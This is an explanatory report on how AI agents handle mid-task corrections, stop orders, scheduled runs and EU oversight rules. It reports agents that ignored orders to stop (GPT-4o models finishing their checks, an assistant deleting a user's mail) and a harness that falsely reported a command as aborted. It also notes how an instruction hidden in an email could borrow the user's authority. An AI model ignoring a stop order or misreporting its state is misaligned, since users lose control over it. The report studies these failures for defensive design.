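The assistant should ask the user to confirm any action that can be neither undone nor compensated for. Asking delays the task, but with a checkpoint the task can wait overnight for an answer, whereas nothing done later can reduce the harm from a mistake. The assistant should ask just before it acts, after checking the current facts. Where it can, it should also leave such actions until last, for example by holding a hotel room with free cancellation before buying a non-refundable flight.

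The same applies when the assistant can't tell whether an irreversible action has happened, such as an email that may have gone out just before the pause. In Li's tests, one service gave agents no way to check whether a post had appeared. The strongest models usually asked a human operator, who knew the answer, and duplicated 13 percent of these actions. When they could check for themselves, they duplicated about 30 percent, because they trusted a check that could miss a request still on its way.

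## Experiments on interrupting language models in mid-task

Researchers have interrupted language models at chosen points in a task to see how well they revise a plan. One study interrupted agents working on websites, and another interrupted the reasoning that a model writes before it answers.

### Changing a request partway through

In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) built a test called InterruptBench from 165 web tasks with known answers. The agent works on a forum, a code-hosting site, a map, an online shop and a shop's administration pages. For each task, they prepared three faulty opening requests, each with a message that corrects it.

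- In an addition, the opening request leaves out a detail and the message supplies it.
- In a revision, the request contains a mistake and the message corrects it.
- In a retraction, the request includes an extra condition and the message drops it.

The request and the message together always mean the same as the original task, so the result can be graded against the original answer.

The agent first carries out the faulty request to the end. If that takes ten actions, the researchers replay the first six, insert the message and let the agent continue from there. They interrupt at 60 percent by default. They then measure how many tasks the agent solves within k actions after the message:

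SR(k) = (tasks solved within k actions after the interruption) / (all tasks)

This success rate climbs quickly up to about ten actions and then levels off. After an addition, Claude Opus 4.5 had solved about 50 percent of the tasks by the tenth action and 55 percent by the thirtieth. If an agent shows no sign of correcting itself after about ten actions, waiting longer will probably not help, and the user may do better to stop it.

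The table shows the percentage of tasks each model eventually solved, calculated from the study's task counts. Figures in brackets are for runs that never received the message but were marked against the corrected request.

| Model | Addition | Revision | Retraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55 (13) | 54 (2) | 52 (30) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44 (13) | 41 (4) | 39 (26) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38 (8) | 37 (5) | 38 (18) |
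| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 30 (12) | 26 (2) | 30 (16) |
| Qwen3 | 27 (8) | 26 (1) | 28 (20) |
| Mistral Large 3 | 22 (8) | 18 (2) | 19 (13) |

Agents that didn't receive a revision almost always failed because they were answering the wrong question, but agents that didn't receive a retraction often succeeded, since a result that meets an unnecessary condition can still be correct.

The results in brackets show that the agents used the messages, but not how much the interruption itself hurt their performance. To measure that, the researchers would have needed a third set of runs in which the agent had the complete request from the start. Opus failed on nearly half the tasks after a message, but some of those tasks may have been too hard for it even without an interruption.

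In one failed run, the agent was comparing walking and driving times from downtown Pittsburgh to Carnegie Mellon University when the user asked it to start from Randyland, a local museum, instead. It didn't fully replace the old starting point in the map's route form, so it reported times for the wrong route. In a successful run, the agent changed the form and recalculated before it answered. *EchoChain* (2026), a test of voice assistants, describes a similar failure, in which an assistant acknowledges that the user avoids caffeine and then recommends a drink that contains it. An assistant's acknowledgement of a correction is therefore weak evidence that it has applied the correction to the task.

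### What the interruptions cost

Additions barely changed the number of actions the models took, but they increased the amount of text written per task by 44 percent for Haiku, 22 percent for Sonnet and 8 percent for Opus. Most of the extra text from Haiku and Sonnet came in tasks that failed with or without the message. After revisions and retractions, Opus wrote 28 percent less than in the runs without a message, where it kept working on a mistaken or overly strict request.

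Agents sometimes solved a task without the message but failed it with the message. This happened in one to five tasks per model for additions, none to two for revisions and five to ten for retractions. These 70 failures amount to about one in five of the 335 tasks that the agents solved without the message. Zou and colleagues call such cases relatively rare, which is true as a share of all 2,970 comparisons. Some of the failures may be due to chance, because a model can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Sonnet took an average of 22 extra actions on the four tasks it failed this way after an addition.

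The researchers also sent up to three messages in a row, each fixing a different fault in the opening request. Opus solved 5 percent of tasks with no messages, 21 percent with one, 36 percent with two and 42 percent with three. Each message supplied information the agent needed, so this doesn't show that frequent interruptions help.

Comparing agents that had received all the corrections is more informative. Opus solved 42 percent of tasks after three messages but at least 52 percent when a single message was enough. DeepSeek and Mistral also did worse with three messages, while Haiku and Sonnet did about equally well either way. DeepSeek solved only one fewer task after the third message than after the second, which the study presents as a sign that later updates can interfere with earlier ones.

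The timing of the message also mattered. Opus solved 47 percent of tasks when the message came a fifth of the way through and 57 percent when it came at four fifths, while DeepSeek's success rate fell from 30 to 24 percent. Zou and colleagues conclude that stronger models can repair a plan they have already partly carried out, while weaker ones have trouble departing from it. The evidence for this is thin, because Sonnet also did worse with later messages, and the published results for Haiku are identical to DeepSeek's at three of the four positions, which looks like a copying error.

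### Interrupting a model while it reasons

Many current models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, cut this reasoning off at points between 10 and 90 percent of its full length, inserted a message and let the model continue. The problems covered programming and mathematics, from school arithmetic to the AIME, a difficult competition. The main tests used Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Magistral Small 1.2, whose weights anyone can download.

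**Stopping the reasoning.** A hard stop ends the model's reasoning and requires an answer. Answers were usually more accurate when the stop came later, so partial reasoning has some value. But when the researchers stopped the models early in difficult problems, the models often kept reasoning inside the answer, making it up to ten times longer than normal. Wu and colleagues call this "reasoning leakage". In programming tasks, the reasoning moved into code comments, which the computer ignores.

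The researchers also forced the model to begin with the final result. This tended to shorten answers to mathematics problems but made them less accurate, and it had little effect on programming. A small model, Qwen3-1.7B, first answered a question about someone's age with 12, then explained its reasoning and arrived at the correct answer, 24, which a user in a hurry might not have read.

**Asking the model to hurry.** In this test, the model could continue reasoning, but the inserted message said that the user wanted an answer as soon as possible. Qwen3 and GPT-OSS wrote less, while Magistral changed little. Accuracy held up on easy problems but fell by up to 30 percent on difficult ones. Most of the loss came from what the researchers call "panic", in which the model stops reasoning almost at once, after using less than 1 percent of its remaining space.

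GPT-OSS-20B did this on 30 percent of AIME problems when the message came 30 percent of the way through, but on only 5 percent when it came at 90 percent. The larger GPT-OSS-120B panicked more often, in 53 percent of cases compared with 31 percent for the 20B model. When the request to hurry came late, models sometimes wrote more than they would have without it, because they spent time responding to it.

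The loss can be hard to spot because a wrong answer can look as careful as a correct one. In one example, GPT-OSS was working out the odds in a lottery and had correctly counted 115 winning draws when the message arrived. It then wrote a tidy solution with headings and repeated the correct count, but got the last division wrong.

The researchers gave the model a problem with altered numbers or conditions, then sent the correct ones while it was reasoning. Accuracy fell by up to 60 percent when the correction came late. About 80 percent of the errors in this test involved "self-doubt", in which the model treated the correction as possibly wrong and often continued with the old version, even though the researchers had instructed it to expect updates.

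A short addition to the message, written in the model's voice, included the sentence "I have verified that the update is provided by the user." It removed the problem on the two easier sets of mathematics problems and reduced it on the AIME and in programming, although Qwen3 remained fragile when it wrote code. A paraphrase worked about as well. With the addition, the models usually needed less reasoning in total than if they had started again.

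Some doubt may be useful, however. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) found that models express more doubt immediately after any change to their reasoning, even a harmless one, and that their doubt returns to its usual level within about five sentences. Doubt was slightly more common in attempts that ended with the right answer.

A personal assistant also reads text from strangers. If the harness added the sentence about verification to everything that arrived during a run, an instruction hidden in an email would gain the user's authority. The harness should add the sentence only to messages it receives directly from the user's account.

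The researchers could not interrupt closed models mid-reasoning, because the companies that run them don't let outsiders edit that reasoning. Instead, they switched off GPT-5.4-Mini's built-in reasoning and had it write out its reasoning in its visible answer. All three failures appeared, but the model performed far below its normal level in this setup, so the result is weak evidence of how closed models behave in ordinary use.

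### A plain order to stop

Neither study tests whether an agent obeys an order to stop acting, which is what Summer Yue needed when her assistant was deleting her mail. InterruptBench's messages help the agent finish its task, and Wu and colleagues' hard stop ends the reasoning but still requires an answer.

Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, tested whether agents obey an order to stop. While the agents were running a series of harmless checks on a server, a notice told them that the operation had been halted and to issue no more commands. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini didn't stop in any of 40 trials. They never mentioned the notice when it appeared in a command's output, and when it arrived as a message in the conversation, they always acknowledged it, but only after finishing the checks. Gemini 2.5 Flash received the notice in command output and stopped in 16 of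 20 trials.

Ignoring orders found in command output isn't always a fault, because an attacker could put them there. The trials with a message in the conversation are more worrying for users, who would type a request to stop there. However, the notice read like an official server announcement, not like a person saying "stop". The two OpenAI models are also old.

A further test covered six models, including the newer Claude Sonnet 5. When the model decided whether to stop, the agents stopped in 28 of 120 trials, 20 of them Gemini's. When the harness watched for the notice and ended the run itself, all 120 stopped. The design guaranteed that result, as Munirathinam points out, but it confirms that the mechanism worked with all six models and didn't stop any run by mistake.

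The harness still has to stop the program that is already running. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) describes a harness that reported a command as "aborted" while the command kept running for about 30 seconds and finished its work.

### Results with newer models

Newer models have replaced most of those in the two main studies, but later tests suggest that interruptions still cause trouble. *Async-RBench* (Zeng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, on 200 tasks in which helper agents reported back to a main agent. Unlike InterruptBench, it compared two ways of delivering the reports. In one version they arrived one at a time while the main agent was working, and in the other they arrived together once the helpers had finished.

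All nine models did worse when the reports arrived during the work, with an average success rate of 26.0 percent, against 29.7 percent otherwise. Some of this modest gap may come from differences between the reports, because the helpers ran separately for each version. Telling three of the models to rebuild their plan after every report raised their scores for handling the reports by only about 3 points out of 100. Telling a model to rethink everything is therefore a poor substitute for working out which parts of the plan a new fact affects.

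Tests of voice assistants come closer to the case of a user who changes their mind. *Joi-Bench-Task* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested five commercial ones, including GPT Live 1.0, Gemini 3.8 Live and Grok Voice 3.0. A simulated user made five requests and then, while the assistant was working on them, added a sixth, withdrew one or asked to hear one result first. After such changes, the best assistant delivered all the required results in 55 percent of cases.

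The simulated user also interrupted spoken reports to ask for a pause or ask a question. Four of the five assistants then left out at least 23 percent of the information on average. A listener who asks for a moment to answer the door may never learn that part of the report is missing. The test counts a withdrawn request as handled if the assistant leaves the result out of its report, but a user who withdrew a request for a hotel booking would also need to know that the assistant hadn't made the booking.

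Returning to a suspended task is a different skill from accepting a correction. *Preemptive Instruction Following with Resumption* (2026) points out that InterruptBench only changes the current request. Its own experiment gives a navigating agent a second task to complete before it returns to the first. *IHBench* (2026) interrupts voice agents partway through a stage of a procedure, so they have to work out where they left off.

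Developers can also train models to handle interruptions. *Apodex 1.1* (2026) describes a research agent trained on examples in which users correct facts, ask about progress, or tell it to pause, resume or cancel. The agent is meant to keep finished work that is still valid and redo only what has changed. Such training should help with steering.

### Asking a model to hurry or do less

Telling an assistant to hurry can damage the result more than stopping it, because the request changes how the model does the remaining work. Stopping it leaves the finished work as it was. An assistant told to hurry while booking a hotel in Lisbon might skip the cancellation terms, and its confirmation would look the same as if it had read them.

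A request to do less can also reduce work the user wanted done. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) gave agents analytical tasks in which they sometimes had to stop because an earlier step had failed. When the instructions said that a justified stop counted as completing the task, GPT-6 Astra stopped correctly in 79 percent of the cases that called for it, up from 23 percent. But it also stopped more often when it should have continued, and its accuracy in those cases fell from 82 to 67 percent. An assistant told "don't overdo it" may similarly cut back on useful work along with the excess.

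A request to slow down may have no effect. Bengio and colleagues list throttling as the mildest intervention. Agents ran about as many commands when Munirathinam's server asked them to limit their pace as when it didn't, though the task often took only one command, so there was little to slow down. Still, a model has no clear sense of its own pace, so a harness can count actions and enforce a limit instead.

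Software outside the model can also save time without changing how the model reasons. *Selective Reasoning for Typed Decision Models* (2026) describes a controller that checks intermediate answers and ends the reasoning once it accepts one. This cut the average time by 34 percent, and correct answers fell only from 654 to 652 out of 768. The questions took only a few seconds each, so the result may not carry over to long tasks. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models*, compared several such methods and found that some models continued to reason after a forced stop. They also found that longer reasoning sometimes turned a correct answer into a wrong one, so stopping early doesn't always reduce accuracy.

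For a personal assistant, this suggests treating "hurry up" as a change to the task. The harness could offer the user the results so far, or let the assistant finish and report which checks it skipped. Either way, approval rules should still apply, so a hurried assistant has to ask before it pays for the room.

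## Which agents can be stopped, and how often users stop them

A user can interrupt an assistant only if it has a control for doing so. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) recorded which controls are documented for 30 prominent agents. Twelve of the agents are chat assistants with tools, such as ChatGPT; five operate a browser, phone or computer; and 13 automate work inside companies. The index has 45 fields for each agent, from its price to its safety tests, and one covers ways to stop it.

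Twenty of the 30 agents have a documented way to pause or stop them. Four that carry out tasks on their own have no documented way: Alibaba's Mobile-Agent, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx Orchestrate and n8n's agent builder. Of these four, only Mobile-Agent, which operates a phone, is close to a personal assistant. The other three are business platforms. Staufer and colleagues don't discuss the remaining six agents, some of which may not need an entry because the field mainly concerns agents that run continuously or start on a trigger.

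Breeze shows why being able to stop an agent matters most when the agent starts by itself. Users choose which actions need approval, and by default all of them do. But an agent triggered by a change in the company's data can work in the background without approval. Staff then can't reject a bad action beforehand, so they need a way to end the run.

On some business platforms, the customer can only halt every agent at once or withdraw the whole deployment. A company that wants to stop one agent from sending wrong invoices would also have to stop the one that answers its customers, so its staff may hesitate to use the stop control.

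Two browser agents, Perplexity's Comet and Browser Use, gave users no easy way to step in between sending a request and getting the result. Users may still have been able to end a run, since neither agent is among the four with no documented way to stop them. But someone who saw Comet enter the wrong travel dates could not easily correct them and let it continue.

### Why missing documentation doesn't prove a missing control

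The Index uses "None found" when the researchers found no public information and "None" when they confirmed that a feature doesn't exist. They read documentation, watched demonstrations and sometimes opened accounts to look at the interface, but they ran no experiments. For open-source agents, they read the documentation but not the code. Mobile-Agent and n8n publish their harness, so a programmer could look for a stop function there. Someone who runs either on their own computer can also kill the process, as Summer Yue did.

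The developers had four weeks to correct their entries. Only 23 percent responded, and only four of the 30 entries received substantive comments. A company that has a stop button but didn't describe it publicly or respond would therefore look the same as a company without one.

The entries are also almost a year old. The AI Agent Index's *Further Details* describes them as a snapshot from 31 December 2025 and invites corrections. Anyone considering one of these products can check its current documentation, then start a long, harmless task and try to stop it.

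That trial is worth doing even when a product has a documented stop control. According to the entry for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the user can pause or stop it at any time. The entry doesn't cover whether background commands also end or what happens to half-finished work. OpenClaw, which isn't among the 30, had a documented stop command when it ignored Yue's messages. An entry in this field is evidence only that a control exists, and even the first of the five tests requires more than that.

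### How often users interrupt

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which analyses use of Claude Code, has the best public data on how people use such a control. By default, Claude Code asks for approval before each action, but users can switch to automatic approval. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, it asks a question or the user interrupts it. Half of all turns last less than about 45 seconds.

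| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% (at about 10 sessions) | About 9% |
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% (under 50 sessions) | Over 40% (at 750 sessions) |

Anthropic also examined why users interrupted, in a sample of 500,000 interruptions. Claude inferred the reasons from the sessions and grouped similar ones, and the published list leaves out the less common reasons. The right-hand column relates the listed reasons to the kinds of interruption defined earlier.

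| Reason for interrupting | Share | Closest kind |
|---|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% | Steer |
| Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% | Stop or steer |
| The user had enough help to continue alone | 7% | Stop |
| The user wanted to take the next step personally | 7% | Stop or pause |
| To change the requirements | 5% | Steer |

At least 37 percent of interruptions therefore steered the agent with new information or instructions, rather than only stopping it. These users need to be able to redirect a coding agent as well as stop it.

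Claude Code also stopped to ask questions more often than users interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. When it stopped by itself, it did so to offer the user a choice between approaches in 35 percent of cases, to gather test results or other diagnostic information in 21 percent, to clarify a vague request in 13 percent, and to seek approval for an action in only 11 percent. Anthropic cautions that some questions may be unnecessary or come at the wrong moment, and that features such as a planning mode may affect the numbers.

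### Whether users move from approving to monitoring

Anthropic attributes the two rising rates to a change in how users supervise. New users check each action in advance, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work, watch it, and step in when something goes wrong.

This is plausible, but longer turns could produce the same rise in interruptions. Suppose that a user has a 1 percent chance of interrupting at each action, however experienced they are. In a turn of n actions, the chance of an interruption is

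1 − 0.99ⁿ

This gives 4.9 percent for five actions and 11.4 percent for twelve. Those lengths are realistic, because Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found that a novice's prompt typically set off about five actions and an expert's about twelve. So the interruption rate could rise from 5 to 9 percent even if nobody watched more closely.

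This calculation is rough because the later study rates how well people know the task, not how long they have used Claude Code. The difference in turn length is also smaller for similar work, where each step up the study's five-point expertise scale adds about 9 percent more actions. From the bottom of the scale to the top, five actions would become seven, and the interruption rate would rise to just under 7 percent. Longer turns would then account for about half of the increase.

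Selection is another possible cause. The data on automatic approval cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the study on 18 February 2026, so anyone who reached 750 sessions had to start about five a day. People who disliked or distrusted the tool would seldom get that far. The later study found that when a session ran into trouble, novices abandoned it 19 percent of the time and everyone else 5 to 7 percent. If people who give up easily also leave early, the remaining users will interrupt more on average, even if no individual's behavior has changed.

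Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, and users interrupted more often on complex tasks. Some of the rise in automatic approval may come from people changing a default setting they found annoying. The work also changed over the same months, with the share of sessions spent fixing broken code falling from 33 to 19 percent between October 2025 and April 2026. New users reached high session counts only late in this period, so part of the apparent effect of experience may be due to the date.

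Between August and December, interventions by Anthropic's own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This doesn't contradict the other result, which is a rate per turn rather than per session, but it shows that interventions can fall as well as rise when people rely more on the agent.

To tell these explanations apart, Anthropic would have to follow the same people over time on similar tasks and compare how often they interrupt with and without automatic approval. The published results give the two rates separately, so they don't show whether the extra interruptions happened in the automatically approved sessions.

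Even a confirmed shift towards interrupting wouldn't show how closely users watch the agent. Experienced users let about 91 percent of turns run without interruption, and they may have followed those turns carefully or not watched them at all. One of the most common reasons for interrupting is that the agent is stuck, which users can notice without reading its work.

Anthropic concludes that regulators should ask whether people can monitor an agent and intervene, rather than require a person to approve every action. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this conclusion, because it sells a product that an approval rule would slow down. But the off-switch game supports part of its argument, because approval given without reading adds no protection.

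The argument is weaker for a personal assistant. Programmers can test code before they release it, and with turns this short they are often still at the keyboard, while someone whose assistant sorts mail overnight is asleep. Anthropic's wider data, from other companies' use of its models, suggest that only 0.8 percent of agents' actions are irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Sending email is an ordinary part of a personal assistant's work, and the assistant should still ask before doing it, as it should before other irreversible actions.

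### The stop button in the EU AI Act

For systems that the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, classes as high-risk, Article 14 generally requires that people be able to intervene, not that they approve each action. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people who oversee such a system must be able to interrupt it through "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts it in a safe state. They must also be able to understand its limits, monitor it, and disregard or reverse its output. How far each duty goes depends on the system's risks, autonomy and setting.

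The requirement falls mainly on the provider, the company that develops the system and puts it on the market. The provider must build oversight measures into the system where technically feasible, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. The deployer assigns the people who oversee the system. Someone who uses an assistant only for private purposes isn't a deployer under the Act.

A halt "in a safe state" goes further than the first two of the five tests. An assistant stopped in the middle of a payment might have to find out, before the run ends, whether the money has gone. But Article 14 is meant to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, and it doesn't require that the user's drafts survive, that data collection end, or that the user keep the same price and features. Like the Singapore Consensus, it is written with operators in mind.

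Many personal assistants fall outside Article 14 because their intended purpose isn't high-risk. A system is high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside safety assessment. It is also high-risk if it is intended for a use in one of eight areas, which Mondaq's *EU AI Act* lists as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and the justice system together with democratic processes. Sorting newsletters and booking trains fall under none of these. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, also clarifies that a system intended solely for functions such as user assistance or convenience is not a safety component.

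Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), an assistant counts as high-risk if its provider presents it as useful for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertising shows the assistant ranking job applicants. In *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026), the law firm DLA Piper considers this a potentially high bar for products such as ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot. Even the final version of the guidelines won't bind the courts.

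Responsibility can also pass to the user. If a small business sets up an assistant sold for sorting mail to select job applicants, the business may become the provider of a high-risk system. It would then have to ensure that the system has a working stop, even though it may have no access to the harness. The owner therefore has a reason to check the stop before using an assistant for hiring.

None of this applies yet. The high-risk rules were due in August 2026, but the amending regulation postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), they now take effect on 2 December 2027 for the eight listed areas and on 2 August 2028 for regulated products. A system in one of the eight areas that is on the market by the 2027 date has to comply only if its maker substantially modifies it afterwards. Existing systems intended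 for public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2030. An assistant released next year could therefore remain outside Article 14, even if its uses are high-risk, until an update substantially modifies it.

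## Assistants that act on a schedule, and how to slow them down

A personal assistant may start a run on a timer at three in the morning, and its user can't interrupt work they don't know has begun. To slow the assistant down, the user has to change what starts it.

### What makes an assistant act unasked

Four things can start a run without a message from the user.

- A heartbeat is a timer that wakes the assistant at fixed intervals to look for something to do.
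- A scheduled job carries out a particular task at a set time, such as a summary of overnight mail at seven.
- An outside event, such as the arrival of an email, starts a run whenever it happens.
- A follow-up is a later check that the assistant sets for itself.

OpenClaw has used all four. In April 2026, as OpenClaw documented it, the heartbeat worked like this:

1. Every 30 minutes by default, or every hour with some Anthropic logins, the harness sent the model a standing prompt to read a checklist and follow it.
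2. The model worked through the checklist, a short text file with items such as a quick look for urgent mail.
3. If nothing needed attention, the model replied with a fixed acknowledgement, which the harness threw away.
4. Otherwise, the harness delivered the reply as a message, provided the user had chosen somewhere to send it.

The acknowledgement is silent because people who hear "all clear" every half hour soon ignore all notifications, including the important ones, according to Datawhale's tutorial on this design, *Message Loops and Event-Driven Design*. But a heartbeat with nothing to report then looks the same as one that has broken.

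OpenClaw has since replaced the separate heartbeat with an ordinary scheduled job. A new installation gets a job called "Proactive check". It runs every 30 minutes, unless the model's provider sets another interval, and waits until the assistant is idle. The user can edit or delete it, and OpenClaw does not recreate a deleted job after a restart.

Other scheduled jobs can run once, at a fixed interval or by a calendar rule. OpenClaw's *Automation schedules* also describes jobs that start when a command finishes or when a program they watch prints something new. OpenClaw's *Gmail PubSub triggers* recommends a setup in which each new email starts its own run. The number of runs then depends on how much mail arrives, so changing a timer doesn't affect it.

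OpenClaw could also create its own follow-ups until August 2026, when version 2026.8.1 removed the feature. OpenClaw's *Inferred commitments* describes a hidden second pass over the recent conversation that looked for reasons to check in later. If the user mentioned an interview, the assistant might ask the next day how it had gone. The feature was off by default and limited to three check-ins a day per conversation, which users could list and dismiss.

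The model can set the delay before a recurring job's next run, but the harness keeps that delay between a minimum and a maximum. If the user starts a repeating task with the /loop command and gives no interval, the limits are one minute and one hour, so the task could run anywhere from about 24 times a day to more than a thousand.

### What "less often" can mean

Someone who wants an assistant to act less often may want fewer wake-ups, fewer actions, fewer messages or a smaller set of permissions. Changing one of these may not change the others.

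The number of daily wake-ups is 24 hours divided by the interval, so a 30-minute heartbeat wakes the assistant 48 times a day and a four-hour one six times. The table assumes that the assistant checks the inbox each time it wakes.

| Setting | Wake-ups a day | Inbox inspections | Messages to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every 30 minutes | 48 | 48 | Up to 48 |
| Every 30 minutes, from 09:00 to 22:00 only | 26 | 26 | Up to 26 |
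| Every four hours | 6 | 6 | Up to 6 |
| Every 30 minutes, messages muted | 48 | 48 | 0 |
| Every 30 minutes, no access to mail | 48 | 0 | Up to 48, about other things |

Muting fails the fourth of the five tests for a user who wants privacy. OpenClaw was muted by default in April. Its heartbeat ran, but its messages had no destination until the user chose one.

Settings that look alike can also do different things. In the April version, switching off only the alert messages could leave the check running, while switching off the alerts, the acknowledgements and the status indicator together made the harness skip the run without calling the model. An empty checklist file also prevented the run. If the file was missing, however, the run went ahead and the model chose what to do, so deleting the file to silence the assistant would have given it more discretion.

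Waking the assistant less often doesn't necessarily reduce the number of actions it takes. If 80 newsletters arrive in a day and the assistant files them all, it moves 80 messages whether it wakes 48 times or six. With six wake-ups, it moves more messages at once, and the larger batches take up more of the context window, which brings compaction closer. To reduce the number of actions, the user has to narrow the task or require approval for each move.

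Saving tokens is a poor reason to run heartbeats less often, because starting each one in a fresh session can save more. OpenClaw estimated that a heartbeat uses about 100,000 tokens when it carries the full conversation history and 2,000 to 5,000 when it starts in a fresh session. Six full heartbeats a day would therefore use about 600,000 tokens, while 48 fresh ones would use at most 240,000. Clawbolt, another assistant, saves even more. According to its guide, *Heartbeat*, it first runs quick database queries for things like overdue items and calls the model only if they find something.

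Limiting an assistant's permissions can make frequent activity less risky. OpenClaw's recommended setup for Gmail hands each new email to a separate reader agent that can summarise it but cannot browse the web, run commands or create scheduled jobs. The reader may run a hundred times a day, but it has few means of carrying out an instruction hidden in an email. Without this setup, emails go to the user's default agent, with whatever tools that agent has.

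### ChatGPT and Claude in late 2026

ChatGPT can run reminders, recurring jobs and monitoring tasks that notify the user only if they find a change. A page called Scheduled shows each active task and its next run, and lets the user pause, resume, edit or delete the task (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI expands ChatGPT scheduled tasks with new hub*).

OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* gives the limits on active tasks: three on the Free and Go plans, five on Plus, ten on Business and Edu, and 15 on Pro and Enterprise. Free users can run a recurring task at most once a day, while paying users can run one hourly. A Plus subscriber with five hourly tasks would get 120 runs a day, compared with three for a free user with three daily tasks. If the five hourly tasks are monitoring tasks, the subscriber might see no messages and assume little is happening.

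Tasks also pause automatically when the user goes inactive, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT keeps creeping toward becoming your AI personal assistant*. This is a sensible default for forgotten tasks, but less helpful to someone who is away for August and counting on a task to watch for a visa appointment. If a task stops responding, OpenAI advises users to check the Scheduled page for a pause or a pending approval.

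Whether closing the laptop stops a Claude task depends on where the task runs. The routines described in Anthropic's *Automate work with routines* run on Anthropic's servers and continue when the user's computer is off. A task set to run "only on this computer" needs that computer, but closing the lid may only postpone it, since Anthropic mentions a catch-up run that can start when the app opens. For Claude Tag, a beta product in which Claude works in a team's chat channels, Anthropic's *Set up routines* explains how to list and pause standing work.

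### How often an assistant should speak

ChatGPT had a daily briefing called Pulse until the summer of 2026, when OpenAI retired it in favour of scheduled tasks. OpenAI wrote at the time, in *ChatGPT Pulse*, that proactive features had been most useful when they were personalised, led to action and could be steered by the user. This is a company's account of its own product, and it is more about the content and control of the messages than how many are sent.

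The number of messages an assistant sends is a poor guide to how much of the user's data it reads. A prompt for recreating the briefing, posted in the forum thread *What has ChatGPT Pulse done to help you?*, produces one message each morning with four to six items. To choose them, the assistant reviews recent chats, saved memories and, if connected, Gmail and the calendar, so a single daily run may read more data than many narrow checks.

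A controlled trial of cadence would therefore have to vary the number of checks and the number of messages separately. For example, the assistant could check 48 times a day for one group and six times a day for another, while sending users in both groups at most three messages a day. Researchers could then count the urgent items missed and the users who switched the assistant off in each group.

A gradual reduction chosen by the user is harder to test, because people who slow an assistant down probably differ from those who don't. Researchers could offer the option to a random half of users and compare everyone in that half, including people who never used it, with everyone in the other half.

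### One control and one visible list

A user who slows an assistant's heartbeat may leave its other triggers unchanged. Suppose an assistant has a 30-minute heartbeat, an hourly job that checks a shared calendar, and a mail trigger that starts 60 runs a day, for a total of 132 runs a day. If the user slows the heartbeat to once every four hours, the assistant still runs 90 times a day. The total falls by only about a third, even though the heartbeat, the only control the user knew about, is eight times slower. This reduction fails the second of the five tests.

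OpenClaw's old heartbeat switch still works, but it affects only the jobs that replaced the heartbeat. Turning off the whole scheduler leaves manual and event-driven wake-ups available, according to OpenClaw's *v2026.8.1* release notes. Event-driven triggers have a separate setting, and the Gmail watcher has its own opt-out. A user who wants to stop all activity has to find several settings or shut the program down.

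The remedy is a master control that the harness would check before every run, whatever the trigger. At the strictest setting, the harness would refuse any run that the user had not started by hand. Intermediate settings could slow the assistant down, for instance by making every interval four times longer and holding mail events until the next permitted run.

A master control doesn't show what it is holding back, so the user also needs a list of pending work. The list should cover heartbeats, jobs, event triggers and follow-ups, including paused ones. OpenClaw's basic command lists only enabled jobs, so the user has to ask for the rest.

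The list should show each job's next few dates as well as the rule behind them. Suppose someone wants a job to run at nine on the 15th of the month, but only if that day is a Monday. In the standard notation that OpenClaw uses, the two conditions are alternatives, so the job runs on every 15th and on every Monday. The user would see immediately from the dates that the job runs five or six times a month instead of once at most.

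The last completed run matters too, because a job's next-run time can move forward even if the job didn't run. CoClaw's *Cron*, a community troubleshooting page from March 2026, describes versions of OpenClaw in which this happened. Nous Research's *Cron Internals* describes a rule against this in the Hermes assistant, which must either run each occurrence of a recurring job or log the reason for skipping it.

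A list of scheduled jobs is useful only if new jobs don't pile up without the user noticing. Nous Research prevents Hermes from creating new jobs during a scheduled run, so one job can't set off a chain of others. OpenClaw's assistant offers to schedule a request that the user keeps repeating, but it states the time and the task in plain words and waits for a yes before creating the job. It then runs the job once as a test and removes it if the test fails, according to OpenClaw's *How automations work*.

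### Missed jobs after a pause

If an assistant is paused for all of August, an hourly job misses 744 runs. A scheduler that replayed them all would flood the user with messages on the first of September, and even one catch-up run per job could deliver a month-old weather report and a dozen other stale messages.

To limit the rush of overdue jobs, OpenClaw merges the timer ticks it missed while the computer was asleep. After a restart, it also reschedules overdue jobs that need the model instead of running them immediately. The setting that skips missed jobs applies only to recurring ones, so a one-off reminder about dinner on 5 August could still arrive in September.

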